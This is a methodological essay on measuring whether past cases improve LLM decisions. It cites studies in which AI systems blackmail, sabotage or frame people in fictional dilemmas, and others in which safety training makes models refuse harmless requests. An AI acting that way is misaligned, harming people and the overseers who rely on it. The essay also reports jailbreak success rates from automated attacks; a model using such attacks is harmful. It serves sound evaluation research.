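Similarly, DeepSeek began denying nearly all borderline requests when Yao and colleagues showed it approvable cases wrongly marked as denied. People would have approved about half of the borderline requests they checked.

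Voting over different orders can also make a system look steadier while it gets worse. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* gives an example in which a model compares two answers and picks the right one 60% of the time on average. A program asks it four times, twice with each answer first, and accepts a choice only if it gets at least three votes. If the order has no effect, the right answer wins 47.5% of the time. If the model always picks the right answer in one order but only 20% of the time in the other, the average is still 60% and the variance of the vote count is a third as large, but the right answer wins just 36% of the time because most sets of four votes end in a tie. A desk that showed its precedents in two orders and took a vote could have the same problem.

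### What precedents do to the variance

No published experiment appears to have split the variance this way with and without precedents. The closest is an exploratory comparison in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, which replaced six paraphrased prompts with six that contained worked examples. Qwen's dependence on the wording fell from 0.0034 to 0.0001, but its dependence on which answer came first rose from 0.098 to 0.167, a change about 20 times as large. The examples showed how to judge but were not precedents for the item in question, and the comparison covers only one model.

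Yao and colleagues did not report variances, but their approval rates set an upper limit on the average variance between runs of the same request. The true variance may be much lower, because the rates also reflect differences between requests. For DeepSeek, the limit was 0.247 without precedents, 0.247 with correctly marked approvals and 0.205 with correctly marked denials. Only wrongly marked denials lowered it sharply, to 0.053. These limits can't show whether correct precedents make DeepSeek steadier.

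Even the individual decisions would need careful interpretation, because each repeat in these experiments also reshuffled the precedents. Differences between runs with precedents combine sampling noise and order effects, while differences between runs without them contain only sampling noise. A fair comparison would keep the order fixed for some repeats and change it for others, and use the same paraphrases with and without precedents.

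### When a rewording changes the precedents

A program that retrieves similar cases searches with the text of the request, so rewording the request can bring up different precedents. A customer's request that mentions "co-op mode" may retrieve past cases about removed features, while the same request worded as "I can't play with my friends" may retrieve cases about server failures. If those cases have different verdicts, the repository makes the model's decision depend on wording that would not otherwise have mattered.

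In an invented example, a model judges two wordings of one request. It approves 50% of the time without precedents, 80% of the time with past approvals as precedents, and 20% of the time with past denials.

| Precedents | Approval, first wording | Approval, second wording | V_runs | V_wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The same approvals for both | 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
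| Retrieved separately | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

In both of the last two rows, agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt rises from 50% to 68%. But when the program searches separately for each wording, the total variance is no lower than it was without precedents, so an evaluator who only repeated each prompt would miss the difference between the two rows.

How often this happens depends on the search program and the repository. A keyword search, which Yao and colleagues used in their test of wrong verdicts, depends on shared words. Searching by meaning should handle synonyms better, though the order of the closest cases can still change. If all the nearby cases have the same verdict, swapping one for another may not matter much. The risk is greatest when their verdicts conflict, which is also when a desk most needs consistent decisions. Losing a near-copy could matter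 too, since the verdicts of near-copies affected DeepSeek's decisions far more than those of other cases did.

The evaluator can measure the effect of retrieval by running every paraphrase twice, once with the precedents found for the original wording and once with those found for the paraphrase. The difference between the two values of V_wording is the part caused by retrieval. If that difference is large, the desk could extract the facts of each request into a standard form and search with that. Two customers with the same facts would then get the same precedents, provided the extraction doesn't change with the wording.

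## How is the effect measured when cases are trained into the model?

Evaluators have to compare models trained on different cases, because they can't delete trained-in cases the way they can delete precedents from a prompt. Training avoids a problem with retrieval: the model doesn't look up precedents, so rewording a request can't bring up different ones. But each comparison needs a new training run.

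### Training with different cases

The evaluator starts from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it trained on any cases, and trains a reference model on the full repository. Every other model starts from the same checkpoint and differs from the reference model in one respect. The evaluator keeps a few variants from each family of cases out of training and uses them as targets.

| Design | Change to the training data | What the comparison measures |
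|---|---|---|
| Family removed | Replace one family with the same number of unrelated cases | What the family adds to the other cases |
| Verdicts switched | Keep the family's texts and reverse its verdicts | The effect of the verdicts alone |
| Principles only | Replace all cases with an equal amount of text about the principles | What cases add beyond principles |

Removing a family can make it look unimportant when the model can learn the same lesson from other families. Switching verdicts avoids this, and it usually has a larger effect because the model learns the opposite verdict rather than just missing the original one. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, tried both on OLMo 2, an open model that sometimes complied with harmful requests if they came with an innocuous extra instruction. They ranked the 378,341 pairs of answers in its training data, each with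 one answer marked as better, by their likely contribution to this behavior. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%, while switching which answer was marked as better reduced them by 78%.

The principles-only model is the hardest to match to the case-trained model in amount of training. Repeating a short list of principles until it is as long as the cases might only teach the model to recite it. Instead, the evaluator can have a language model write varied documents that explain the principles and match the cases in total length, then train on them for the same number of steps. These documents must not contain worked examples, or the comparison model will also learn from cases.

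Two training runs on identical data still produce different models, because a random seed sets the order of the examples and any random starting values. The evaluator should therefore repeat each design with several seeds and use the same seeds for the reference model. If p_r is the approval rate with seed r, the effect over R seeds is

effect = (1/R) Σ [p_r(reference) − p_r(changed)].

Suppose three reference models, each trained with a different seed, approve 70%, 62% and 66% of the targets, and their counterparts trained without one family of cases approve 50%, 57% and 46%. The differences are 20, 5 and 20 points, which average 15. An evaluator who used only the second seed would have reported 5 points, and testing that pair on more targets would not have corrected the estimate.

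The number of training runs grows quickly. Testing ten families with five seeds takes 110 runs: five for the reference model, 50 with a family removed, 50 with verdicts switched and five with principles only. Xiao and Aranguri studied a single behaviour because every change required another full training run. Removing cases one at a time takes even more runs. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for 50 training examples and 50 seeds, which took 2,550 runs on GPT-2, a small, old model.

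### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate what removing one training example would do, without training a second model. For a training case z and a target t, the estimate is

I(z, t) = g_tᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

Here g_z is the gradient for the case, which describes how the model's error on it changes with each weight, and g_t is the same for the target. H describes how the gradients change as the weights change. A high score predicts that the model would be worse at producing the text of t if it had been trained without case z. To apply this to verdicts, the evaluator can calculate the score with "approve" as the target's answer, then with "deny", and take the difference. The 2023 paper *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* extended the method to models with up to 52 billion weights by approximating H, which is too large to calculate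 exactly.

The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the error, which is rarely true of language models. It also estimates the effect of removing a single case, which is the wrong quantity for many repositories. If ten near-copies all record a denial, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an influence close to zero, and adding up the ten scores would miss that together they may determine the verdict. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the estimates performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's weights need not lead to a similar change in its behaviour.

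Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked newer versions of the method against retraining. They removed every sentence that had a certain grammatical feature or supported a certain fact, then trained a second model to confirm that it did not learn the feature or fact. They then tested whether influence estimates had ranked the removed sentences highest. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but some did not contain the feature or fact. Similarly, a refund case with a high score might have taught the model how to phrase a denial rather than when to deny a refund.

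Influence estimates are therefore more useful for choosing which families to test than for measuring their effect. Xiao and Aranguri chose what to test in a similar way, but they ranked pairs by comparing the model's internal activity. This cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method. An evaluator can also check influence estimates on a sample. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compares them with the actual results of 100 models, each trained on a random half of the data.

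### Case-augmented deliberative alignment

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether illustrative cases work better than long rules, first in the prompt and then in training.

In the prompt experiment, models received no guidance, a long set of rules covering 12 kinds of harm, or short rules with cases. The table gives the percentage of 313 harmful requests that each model answered. The researchers also used two automated attacks that reword requests to get around a model's refusals.

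| Model | Requests | No guidance | Long rules | Short rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | original | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| | first attack | 44.4 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| | second attack | 19.4 | 62.3 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | original | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| | first attack | 33.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| | second attack | 39.3 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
| Deepthought-8B | original | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| | first attack | 84.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |
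| | second attack | 48.7 | 26.9 | 19.8 |

Short rules with cases beat long rules in every row. But under attack, the smaller Llama model did far worse with either kind of guidance than with none. Long rules also made all three models less helpful on XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

Jin and colleagues prepared three kinds of answer for 500 harmful requests: a bare refusal, reasoning written with the long rules in the prompt, and reasoning written with the short rules and cases in the prompt. They removed the rules and cases from the prompts before training, so the training data contained only the requests and answers. They also trained models to prefer the case-based answers to bare refusals.

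The paper's final method, CADA, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes those with a high reward more likely. The reward was −1 for complying with a harmful request, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a refusal with reasoning. A penalty discouraged large departures from the model's original behaviour. The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered, in the order original, first attack and second attack, followed by the percentage of XSTest requests answered where the paper reports it.

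| Training | Llama 3 8B, harmful | Llama, safe | Deepthought, harmful | Deepthought, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 44.4 / 19.4 | 88.0 | 6.2 / 84.0 / 48.7 | 88.8 |
| Bare refusals | 0 / 37.1 / 9.0 | – | 0 / 51.4 / 6.1 | – |
| Reasoning from long rules | 1.8 / 38.0 / 15.0 | – | 2.9 / 79.9 / 39.7 | – |
| Reasoning from cases | 0.3 / 30.5 / 12.2 | 85.2 | 0.3 / 78.6 / 31.1 | 86.6 |
| Preference for case reasoning | 0.3 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 88.8 | 2.8 / 81.1 / 35.1 | 90.8 |
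| CADA | 0.2 / 20.4 / 8.1 | 89.1 | 0.2 / 76.2 / 23.0 | 91.2 |

CADA also had lower rates than the other case-based methods on two more collections of harmful requests. Scores in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge changed by at most 0.3 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that illustrative cases are better than long, rigid rules.

But their experiments don't isolate the effect of the cases. The prompts with cases also had shorter rules, and no model received the short rules alone. The model trained with long rules and the one trained with cases used the same 500 requests, and both sets of answers were overwhelmingly refusals. The two models therefore trained on nearly the same cases and differed mainly in the reasoning attached to them. Some of the case-based answers were also refusals without reasoning, and training on such refusals alone reduced successful attacks. The experiments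 didn't include reinforcement learning with long rules, so CADA's lead over the other methods isn't evidence that cases work better than rules.

The test requests came from different collections than the training requests, but the paper reports no check for paraphrases between them. More importantly, the right verdict on every harmful test request was refusal, as in training, so a model could do well on them just by refusing more often. Only XSTest required compliance, and CADA's gains there amount to about three requests for Llama and six for Deepthought.

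### Guidelines written from contrasting cases

Training on cases with both verdicts makes it harder for a model to succeed by always refusing. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2025) introduces a method that turns such cases into a written guideline. A model reads a small, balanced set of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and drafts rules for telling them apart. It applies the draft to more examples and rewrites it four times, each time using up to eight harmful requests it wrongly answered and up to eight harmless ones it wrongly refused. It keeps the version that scores best on separate examples.

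The guideline can go in the prompt, or the model can train on answers it wrote while following the guideline. A revised version of the paper tested both on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. These are the results for the 8B model on new requests from WildJailbreak, the collection used for training.

| Guidance | Harmful requests handled safely (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 96.7 |
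| Guideline in the prompt | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| Trained in, no guideline in the prompt | 90.0 | 83.3 |

With the guideline in the prompt, the model was much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. After training, it kept most of the gain in safety but refused about one harmless request in six. As the number of training examples grew, the share of harmful requests handled safely rose from 62.9% to 98.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell sharply after about 150 to 200 examples of each kind. Training on the cases therefore made the model more inclined to refuse overall, as well as better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

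The effect carried over to a different collection, in which harmful requests are disguised as educational questions. The model handled 77.8% of these harmful requests safely, up from 6.7%, and still answered 97.8% of the harmless ones. On XSTest, the share of harmless requests it answered fell only from 97.2% to 95.6%. Testing on XSTest alone would therefore have missed most of the extra refusals on WildJailbreak, whose harmless requests were written to resemble attacks. CADA may cause similar refusals that Jin and colleagues did not detect, because they tested it on disguised harmful requests but not on equally disguised harmless ones.

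On the 8B and 14B models, putting the guideline in the prompt also worked better than putting worked examples there. But the main experiments did not include a model trained on the same requests with answers written without the guideline, so it isn't clear how much of the trained-in effect comes from the guideline and how much from practice on the cases.

### Demonstrations with reasons

A developer can also train on cases that include the reasons for their verdicts. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where an AI system could achieve its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone. The model misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the answers in the training data also discussed the ethics of the decision,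 the rate fell to about 3%. The results were similar when the datasets were the same size.

Those training dilemmas closely resembled the tests, so the researchers also tried training on less similar conversations. In these, a user faces an ethical problem and the model gives advice, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. This dataset worked as well as one 28 times larger that resembled the tests. It also produced the best overall result in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, while training on the similar dilemmas hardly generalised to held-out audits.

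The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In one step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Reasons may help a model apply a case to new situations, much as they increase coverage in Horty's reason model. But the instructions used to produce reasoned answers also encouraged honesty and deference to people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. Anthropic also tested its own model with its own training methods.

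### Particular cases or a general shift?

A model that denies more co-op refunds after training may have learned from the co-op cases, or it may have become stricter about everything. Training on safety rules often makes a model stricter in general. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3-8B model's average safety score rose from 68.9% to 91.2% after training on reasoning about such rules, but the share of harmless requests it refused also rose, from 5.1% to 18.9%.

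Removing a family or switching its verdicts can't distinguish these explanations if the evaluator tests only that family, because either change also alters the overall share of approvals in the training data. A better design exchanges verdicts between two families of equal size. The first model trains on approvals in family A and denials in family B, and the second trains on the reverse, so both see the same number of approvals. If A₁ is the first model's approval rate on held-out targets from family A, and the other rates are named the same way, then

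particular effect = ½ [(A₁ − A₂) − (B₁ − B₂)]

general effect = ½ [(A₁ − A₂) + (B₁ − B₂)].

Suppose A₁ is 75%, A₂ is 35%, B₁ is 40% and B₂ is 70%. The particular effect is 35 points and the general effect is 5, so the models mostly learned which family gets which verdict. If the first model were instead 20 points more lenient than the second on both families, the particular effect would be zero. None of the experiments above exchanges verdicts in this way.

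A model that shows a large particular effect may have memorised the family's wording or learned a rule that applies elsewhere. To distinguish these, the evaluator can add targets that share the family's decisive fact but have a different story, and others from unrelated fields such as warranties. An effect only on near-copies of the family's cases suggests memorisation. If the effect also extends to the different stories but not to the unrelated fields, the model has more likely learned a rule, which is the result a repository for new situations should produce.

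Unrelated targets are hard to choose. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow one value at a time and measured how this changed their behaviour on 66 values, most of which they had not trained on. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other (correlation 0.05). Similarity in the models' internal activity was a better predictor (0.45). An evaluator who assumes that warranty claims are unrelated to refund requests because the two share few words could mistake a general shift for a particular effect, so it is safer to test several fields.

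## What else could explain a gap between cases and principles?

A prompt with past cases differs from a prompt with principles in more than the kind of guidance. It is usually longer, it shows the model which answers are common, and its verdicts often come from the same people who supplied the reference verdicts. Any of these differences can create a gap between the two conditions or hide a real one. To separate their effects, an evaluator adds control conditions that each change only one thing.

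### More text and more information

A longer prompt can help because it contains more about the task, or hurt because the model overlooks the rule that matters. The simplest control pads the principles with irrelevant text until they are as long as the cases. But the padding can also shift verdicts. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, put 50 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, and their answers before a request to review some code. This shifted the answers of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, by 18 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1 Nano's answers shifted by 5, which could be chance.

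Padding matches the length of the cases but not their information. To match the information, the evaluator needs distilled principles. A language model reads the cases and writes down the rules they seem to follow, and the model under test gets those rules instead of the cases. *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions* (2026) uses this kind of setup for business conversations. The same labelled examples go into the prompt either directly or distilled into a summary, a task description, or two lists of criteria, one for each answer. At a refund desk, one criterion might be "approve if an update removed an advertised feature and the customer complained within two weeks".

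If distilled principles work as well as the cases, the repository held useful information, but it did not have to be presented as cases. If the cases work better, the case format may help, or the distillation may have lost something. One distillation is not enough to tell which, because the same model writes different rules each time. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), a robotics paper, therefore had Claude derive each type of rulebook three times and averaged the results.

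The two conditions should also draw on the same cases. If a program retrieves three precedents per request, rules distilled from the whole store contain information that the model in the case condition never received. The guideline that Wang, Zhu and colleagues refined over several rounds may have had this advantage over the worked examples they compared it with. Distilling rules from only the three retrieved cases would be fairer, though it requires an extra model call for every request.

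### The habits of the people who judged

In Chen and Zhang's toxicity task, the rules condition used the same list of signs of toxicity for both groups of raters, and the prompt did not specify which group's ratings the model should match. The case condition used each group's own past ratings, so only there did the model have information about how the groups differed. Because the reference verdicts were each group's average ratings, this extra information alone may explain some of the gain of more than 20 points.

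A refund desk could have the same problem. Suppose its staff usually deny refunds to customers who write rudely, although the policy doesn't mention manners, and this habit determines the verdict on a fifth of the targets. A model given only the principles matches the staff on 75% of the ordinary targets and 25% of the targets affected by the habit. When it is given past cases, it picks up the habit and matches the staff on 75% of both, so its accuracy against the staff's verdicts rises from 65% to 75%. Now suppose independent reviewers, judging from the policy, agree with the staff on the ordinary targets and reach the opposite verdict on those affected by the habit. The past cases then lower the model's accuracy against the reviewers' verdicts from 75% to 65%.

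The evaluator should report both figures. The staff's verdicts are the right standard if the desk wants new decisions to match its established practice, and the reviewers' are if it wants them to follow the policy. Taking the precedents from some employees and the reference verdicts from others would also separate personal habits from practices the whole desk shares.

Independent reviewers can instead bias the comparison against cases. If they judge from the written policy, their verdicts will favor a model that has read the same text, and precedents labeled by another source may look less useful than they are. This may have hidden a real benefit of cases in the study by Majumdar and colleagues. Their annotators agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.81), but the labels on the harmful precedents came from the platform rather than the annotators. To check for this bias, the evaluator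 can have the reviewers judge the precedents as well as the targets, then run the test with each set of verdicts.

### Principles that were badly written

A repository looks more effective when it is compared with a vague policy. Giving the principles-only condition the best policy text available avoids this problem. The best text is not necessarily the longest. Bluesky's policy has about 3,000 words and Meta's about 26,000, but when Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy behind their decisions on moderated posts, 40% of its 177 rules were not cited by either model. A model may use a rule without citing it, so this is only weak evidence that those rules were unnecessary.

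The evaluator can improve the text by testing drafts on a separate set of development cases and revising the rules that lead to mistakes. The case condition should get the same effort, for example in choosing how many precedents to retrieve, because tuning only one condition could itself produce a gap. Neither condition should be tuned on the test cases.

The rules should also be the ones in force when people made the decisions. Chen and Zhang used archived web pages to check that each Reddit community's guidelines had not changed significantly over the period covered by the comments they studied. Without such a check, a policy can look inadequate just because it is newer than the reference verdicts.

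Real policies often illustrate their rules with worked examples. A principles-only condition that includes these examples already contains cases, which can make the repository's effect look smaller than it is. The evaluator should remove the examples or test them separately.

### Format, base rates and the list of answers

Even irrelevant cases show a model how to write its answer, which answers are possible, and how often each occurs (its base rate). If a desk approves 30% of requests and a model without cases approves 60%, learning the base rate could reduce the model's errors just by raising its threshold for approval. A simple control is to add a sentence to the principles saying that the desk approves about 30% of requests.

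The evaluator can go further by shuffling the verdicts among the cases at random. The format and base rate stay the same, but the facts no longer predict the verdict. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) did this with models that process sound. After the shuffle, the models kept to the required answer format just as often. They became noticeably worse at transcribing speech but recognised emotions about as well as before, so the examples for the emotion task may have taught them little about which recordings express which emotion.

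The verdicts have to be shuffled across the whole store, because if the three precedents in a prompt are all approvals, shuffling them among themselves changes nothing. Evaluators sometimes reverse the verdicts instead, which is simple when the only answers are "approve" and "deny". With three answers, each label has to be replaced by the next in a cycle, as *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) does for a task in which one sentence can support, contradict or be neutral towards another. Reversal is the stronger test of whether a model follows verdicts, but shuffling is better for estimating how much format and base rate contribute.

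Unrelated cases, such as hotel bookings shown beside a request about a game, also keep the format but aren't relevant to the decision. Their verdicts can still influence the model, so the evaluator should test them with and without verdicts.

Opaque labels replace the verdict names with meaningless words. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) includes a prompt in which groups of invented words ending in "-om" have the label "quil" and groups ending in "-ak" have the label "zorp". A model can complete the next line only by learning from the examples. If past refund cases carried such labels, a model would have to work out which label goes with which kind of request, and could not rely on its general sense of when to approve something. But opaque labels can also hide a real gain, because they disconnect the cases from a policy written in terms of approval and denial.

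Finally, every condition must use the same list of possible answers. If a program offers only the answers found among the retrieved cases, the task becomes easier in one condition, as Mazzoni and Failla's test with a shortened list of rules showed.

### A vote that does the work

A procedure may get its accuracy from the way it combines cases, with little help from the model. An evaluator can check this by applying the same voting rule to all the retrieved cases without querying the model. Chen and Zhang plotted such a baseline, which counted every retrieved case as a precedent and used the same tie-break.

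In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a moderation system on such a vote. It handles posts on the Chinese platform RedNote that may stir up hostility between men and women, and labels each with one of four risk levels. The system retrieves the 16 most similar posts from a library of 40,000. Each retrieved post has its own similarity threshold, and counts as one vote for its label if the new post meets that threshold. The label with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to the label whose voting posts are more similar to the new post on average. If no retrieved post qualifies, a person decides.

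Lu and colleagues report that this method beat prompted models, fine-tuned models and models that read retrieved examples. The result depends on more than the stored verdicts, even though no language model judges the post after retrieval. Before retrieval, a model trained on 100,000 annotated posts extracts the phrases that might make a post risky. The researchers also set each case's threshold using a separate set of labelled posts. A stricter control would retrieve cases using the post's original text and a general-purpose search model, and give every case an equal vote.

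Combining many judgements can raise accuracy whether or not they concern precedents. If a model is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 15 judgements is right 79% of the time. In practice, a model tends to repeat its errors, so the gain will be smaller. Still, a fair comparison would also have used a majority vote in Chen and Zhang's rules condition, perhaps over 15 versions of the prompt.

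Another weakness of their procedure is that the prompt showed GPT-4 Turbo the moderator's decision on a past comment when asking whether that comment was relevant. A model already likely to remove the new comment could mark past removals as relevant and past approvals as irrelevant, and the "vote of precedents" would then be the model's own judgment. Hiding the moderators' decisions until the model has chosen its precedents would prevent this.

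### Majorities, order and earlier verdicts

Language models tend to repeat answers they have just seen. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed how strong this tendency was in GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. When GPT-3 classified film reviews after seeing four examples, reordering those examples could change its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. It favoured the most common answer among the examples and the last one. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

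To measure such a bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A", which is neither positive nor negative. After one positive and one negative example, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. They corrected for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability for "N/A" and choosing the answer with the larger result. For example, a review with a 60% probability of "positive" would count as negative, because 0.60/0.618 is less than 0.40/0.382. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

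An empty refund request is a less neutral test, because a request with no facts doesn't meet the policy and a model might reasonably deny it. But the order of the precedents still shouldn't change its approval rate, so any difference between orders reveals a bias.

Newer models differ in how much an example's label affects them. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) gave models a single example before asking how two sentences were related. Performance was usually best when the example's label was "entailment", meaning that the first sentence implies the second, but one model showed no significant difference.

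A simple preference for the majority answer probably explains only a small part of what Yao and colleagues found. Their precedents were always unanimous, but the verdict effect was 43 points when the precedents were variants of the target request and only 9 when they were variants of another request. If the preference for the majority were equally strong in both cases, it could account for about a fifth of the larger effect.

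Earlier decisions in the same conversation can also influence the next one. Temkit asked 12 models whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. The models answered each of 63 questions both alone and after a history of 5 to 50 other questions and answers. The answers in the history were mostly "no", mostly "yes" or evenly split. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, question and history, the model's most common answer differed from the one it gave without a history.

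Balancing the earlier answers did not remove the effect. The average shift was 11.3 points after mostly negative histories, 10.1 after balanced ones and 5.3 after mostly positive ones. On code reviews, balanced verdicts also had a much larger effect than factual questions such as ones about capitals. An evaluator who compares balanced precedents with no precedents could therefore still mistake the effect of seeing any verdicts for the effect of what the cases say.

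Temkit describes the overall shift as a move towards "no", but the paper's other figures suggest a move towards "yes". For negative and balanced histories, the score is the share of "no" answers with the history minus the share without it. The score was negative, which means the share of "no" answers fell. In the code reviews, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of only 13% without a history, so its share of "no" answers could hardly have risen by the 30 points reported after a balanced history. The probability of "yes" also rose in both models for which Temkit measured it. The experiments are good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but not that earlier verdicts make models stricter.

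The claim that position makes no difference is also less well supported than it appears. Temkit put five mostly negative answers at the start, at the end or throughout a balanced history of 50, and the shifts were all between 36 and 39 points. But wholly balanced histories had already moved the same two models by 30 and 45 points, so the five answers may have added almost nothing in any position. These results are therefore not a reason to stop rotating precedents.

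The evaluator should start a new conversation for every target in every condition. Three precedents have only six possible orders, so the evaluator can try them all. With ten, the evaluator can rotate the list so that each precedent appears once in each position. Balancing the verdicts is a useful test, but it can hide a real benefit. If the most similar past requests were all denied, the model should know that, and adding approvals to even up the numbers would obscure it.

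### Targets chosen because the model wavers

Only 21% of Yao and colleagues' 310 candidate requests made DeepSeek waver enough to become main targets, and precedents can easily change the outcome of such requests. Another request's precedents shifted verdicts by 11.5 points on the selected requests and 4.0 points on the unselected ones. Weighting these effects by each group's share of the candidates gives about 5.6 points for the whole set. The effect would probably be even smaller on ordinary requests, because the case author wrote all 310 candidates to be close calls.

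Selecting only requests on which the model's decisions vary can also hide a benefit of the repository. If a model wrongly denies a certain kind of request every time, none of those requests would become targets, yet correcting such consistent mistakes may be the most useful thing a repository does.

Choosing targets by a model's mistakes can create a gap even when past cases have no effect. Suppose a model is right on each request 70% of the time, and the evaluator keeps only the requests it got wrong in one run. A second run with no changes will get about 70% of them right. If that second run includes past cases, the repository will appear to have raised accuracy from 0% to about 70%. The evaluator can avoid this by running both conditions again on the chosen targets and ignoring the runs used for selection.

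Targets that are borderline for one model may be settled for another, which complicates comparisons between models. On the fictional policies, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku each gave the same verdict in two runs on 32 of the 34 targets selected for DeepSeek. The verdict effects on those 32 were still 28.1 points for Luna and 31.2 for Haiku, so the effect also appeared on targets where those models had been consistent. But two runs are a weak test of whether a verdict is settled. The safest approach is to report results on a random sample of requests, with the borderline ones as a separate group.

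### From no guidance to a full repository

An evaluator can arrange most of these controls in a sequence where each condition changes one thing. The accuracy figures in the table below are invented. Every condition uses the same targets, answer list and reference verdicts, and each request starts a new conversation. From the fifth row on, the number of cases stays the same and their order rotates.

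| Guidance in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | What the change from the previous row identifies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | – |
| Short principles | 60 | The value of the principles as first written |
| Best available policy text instead | 67 | The cost of vague or incomplete principles |
| Policy and distilled principles | 72 | Information in the cases that rules can express |
| The same, plus unrelated cases without verdicts | 71 | The effect of a longer prompt with case-like text |
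| Relevant cases without verdicts instead | 73 | The effect of the relevant cases' facts |
| Relevant cases with shuffled verdicts | 70 | The effect of format and base rate, and of wrong verdicts |
| Relevant cases with their own verdicts | 76 | The effect of matching the right verdict to each case |

Of the 16-point gap between the second and last rows, seven points come from better policy text and five from information that rules can express, leaving four for showing the cases themselves. An evaluator who compared only those two rows would credit all 16 to the cases. The last step adds six points, but half of that gain only undoes the harm from the shuffled verdicts.

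The size of each step depends on the order of the rows, because cases and detailed rules may overlap. To check for this, the evaluator can add a condition with the policy and the relevant cases but no distilled principles. This condition is also closer to what a refund desk would use. Outside the sequence, the evaluator can also compare the results with a vote among the relevant cases, taken without the model.

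No single control removes all the rival explanations, because each one addresses only part of the difference and may introduce another. Shuffling the verdicts preserves the base rate but gives the model wrong information. Distilled principles match the source of the information but not the length of the prompt. Better policy text doesn't remove the effect of a voting rule. No change to the prompt can correct for biased reference verdicts or for targets chosen because a model wavers on them, so the evaluator has to repeat the important rows with other reference verdicts and other targets.

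Another difficulty is that a distilled principle can be so specific that it is almost a case. *Prompt-Level Distillation* (2026) describes a prompt that turns one labelled example into a general instruction by removing the names and keeping the reason for the label. Applied to a whole repository, this would produce one rule per case, so a program would have to search the rules for those relevant to each request.

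The result model can also make a case and a principle equivalent. If days and hours are the only facts that count, a past approval at ten days and three hours commits the desk to the same decisions as a rule to approve every request within those limits. A language model might still respond differently to the case and the rule, but since both require the same decisions, the difference would come from how it reads them.

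If cases and distilled principles produce equal accuracy, the repository may still be useful, because the principles came from it. The evaluator needs to decide in advance what the test is for. Comparing the policy alone with the policy plus distilled principles or cases measures how much the past decisions help, while comparing the distilled principles with the cases behind them measures only whether showing those decisions as cases helps.

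## How large must an evaluation be to detect the effect?

With too few test cases, chance can hide a real gain from the repository or create the appearance of one. An evaluation's ability to detect the effect depends more on how many unrelated situations it covers than on how many decisions the model makes.

### What counts as one observation

Suppose ten targets all concern the same removed co-op mode. If the repository helps the model with one of them, it will probably help with the others too, so the ten together are less informative than ten unrelated requests. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 when results within a family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 when they are identical. For families of m targets,

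design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. Dividing the number of targets by it gives the effective sample size, though *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes this as an approximation.

The correlation varies widely between collections. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at about 0.74 for maths problems generated from the same template, but the median was 0.034 for programming tasks from the same software project. Across repeated draws of 100 maths problems, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Variants that GPT-4 writes from one refund request may resemble the maths problems more than the programming tasks.

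Repeated runs and rewordings of one case also form a group. *GYROval* (2026) tested models on 225 short scenarios and collected 6,750 runs per model. It reports that counting every run as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

### Comparing conditions on the same targets

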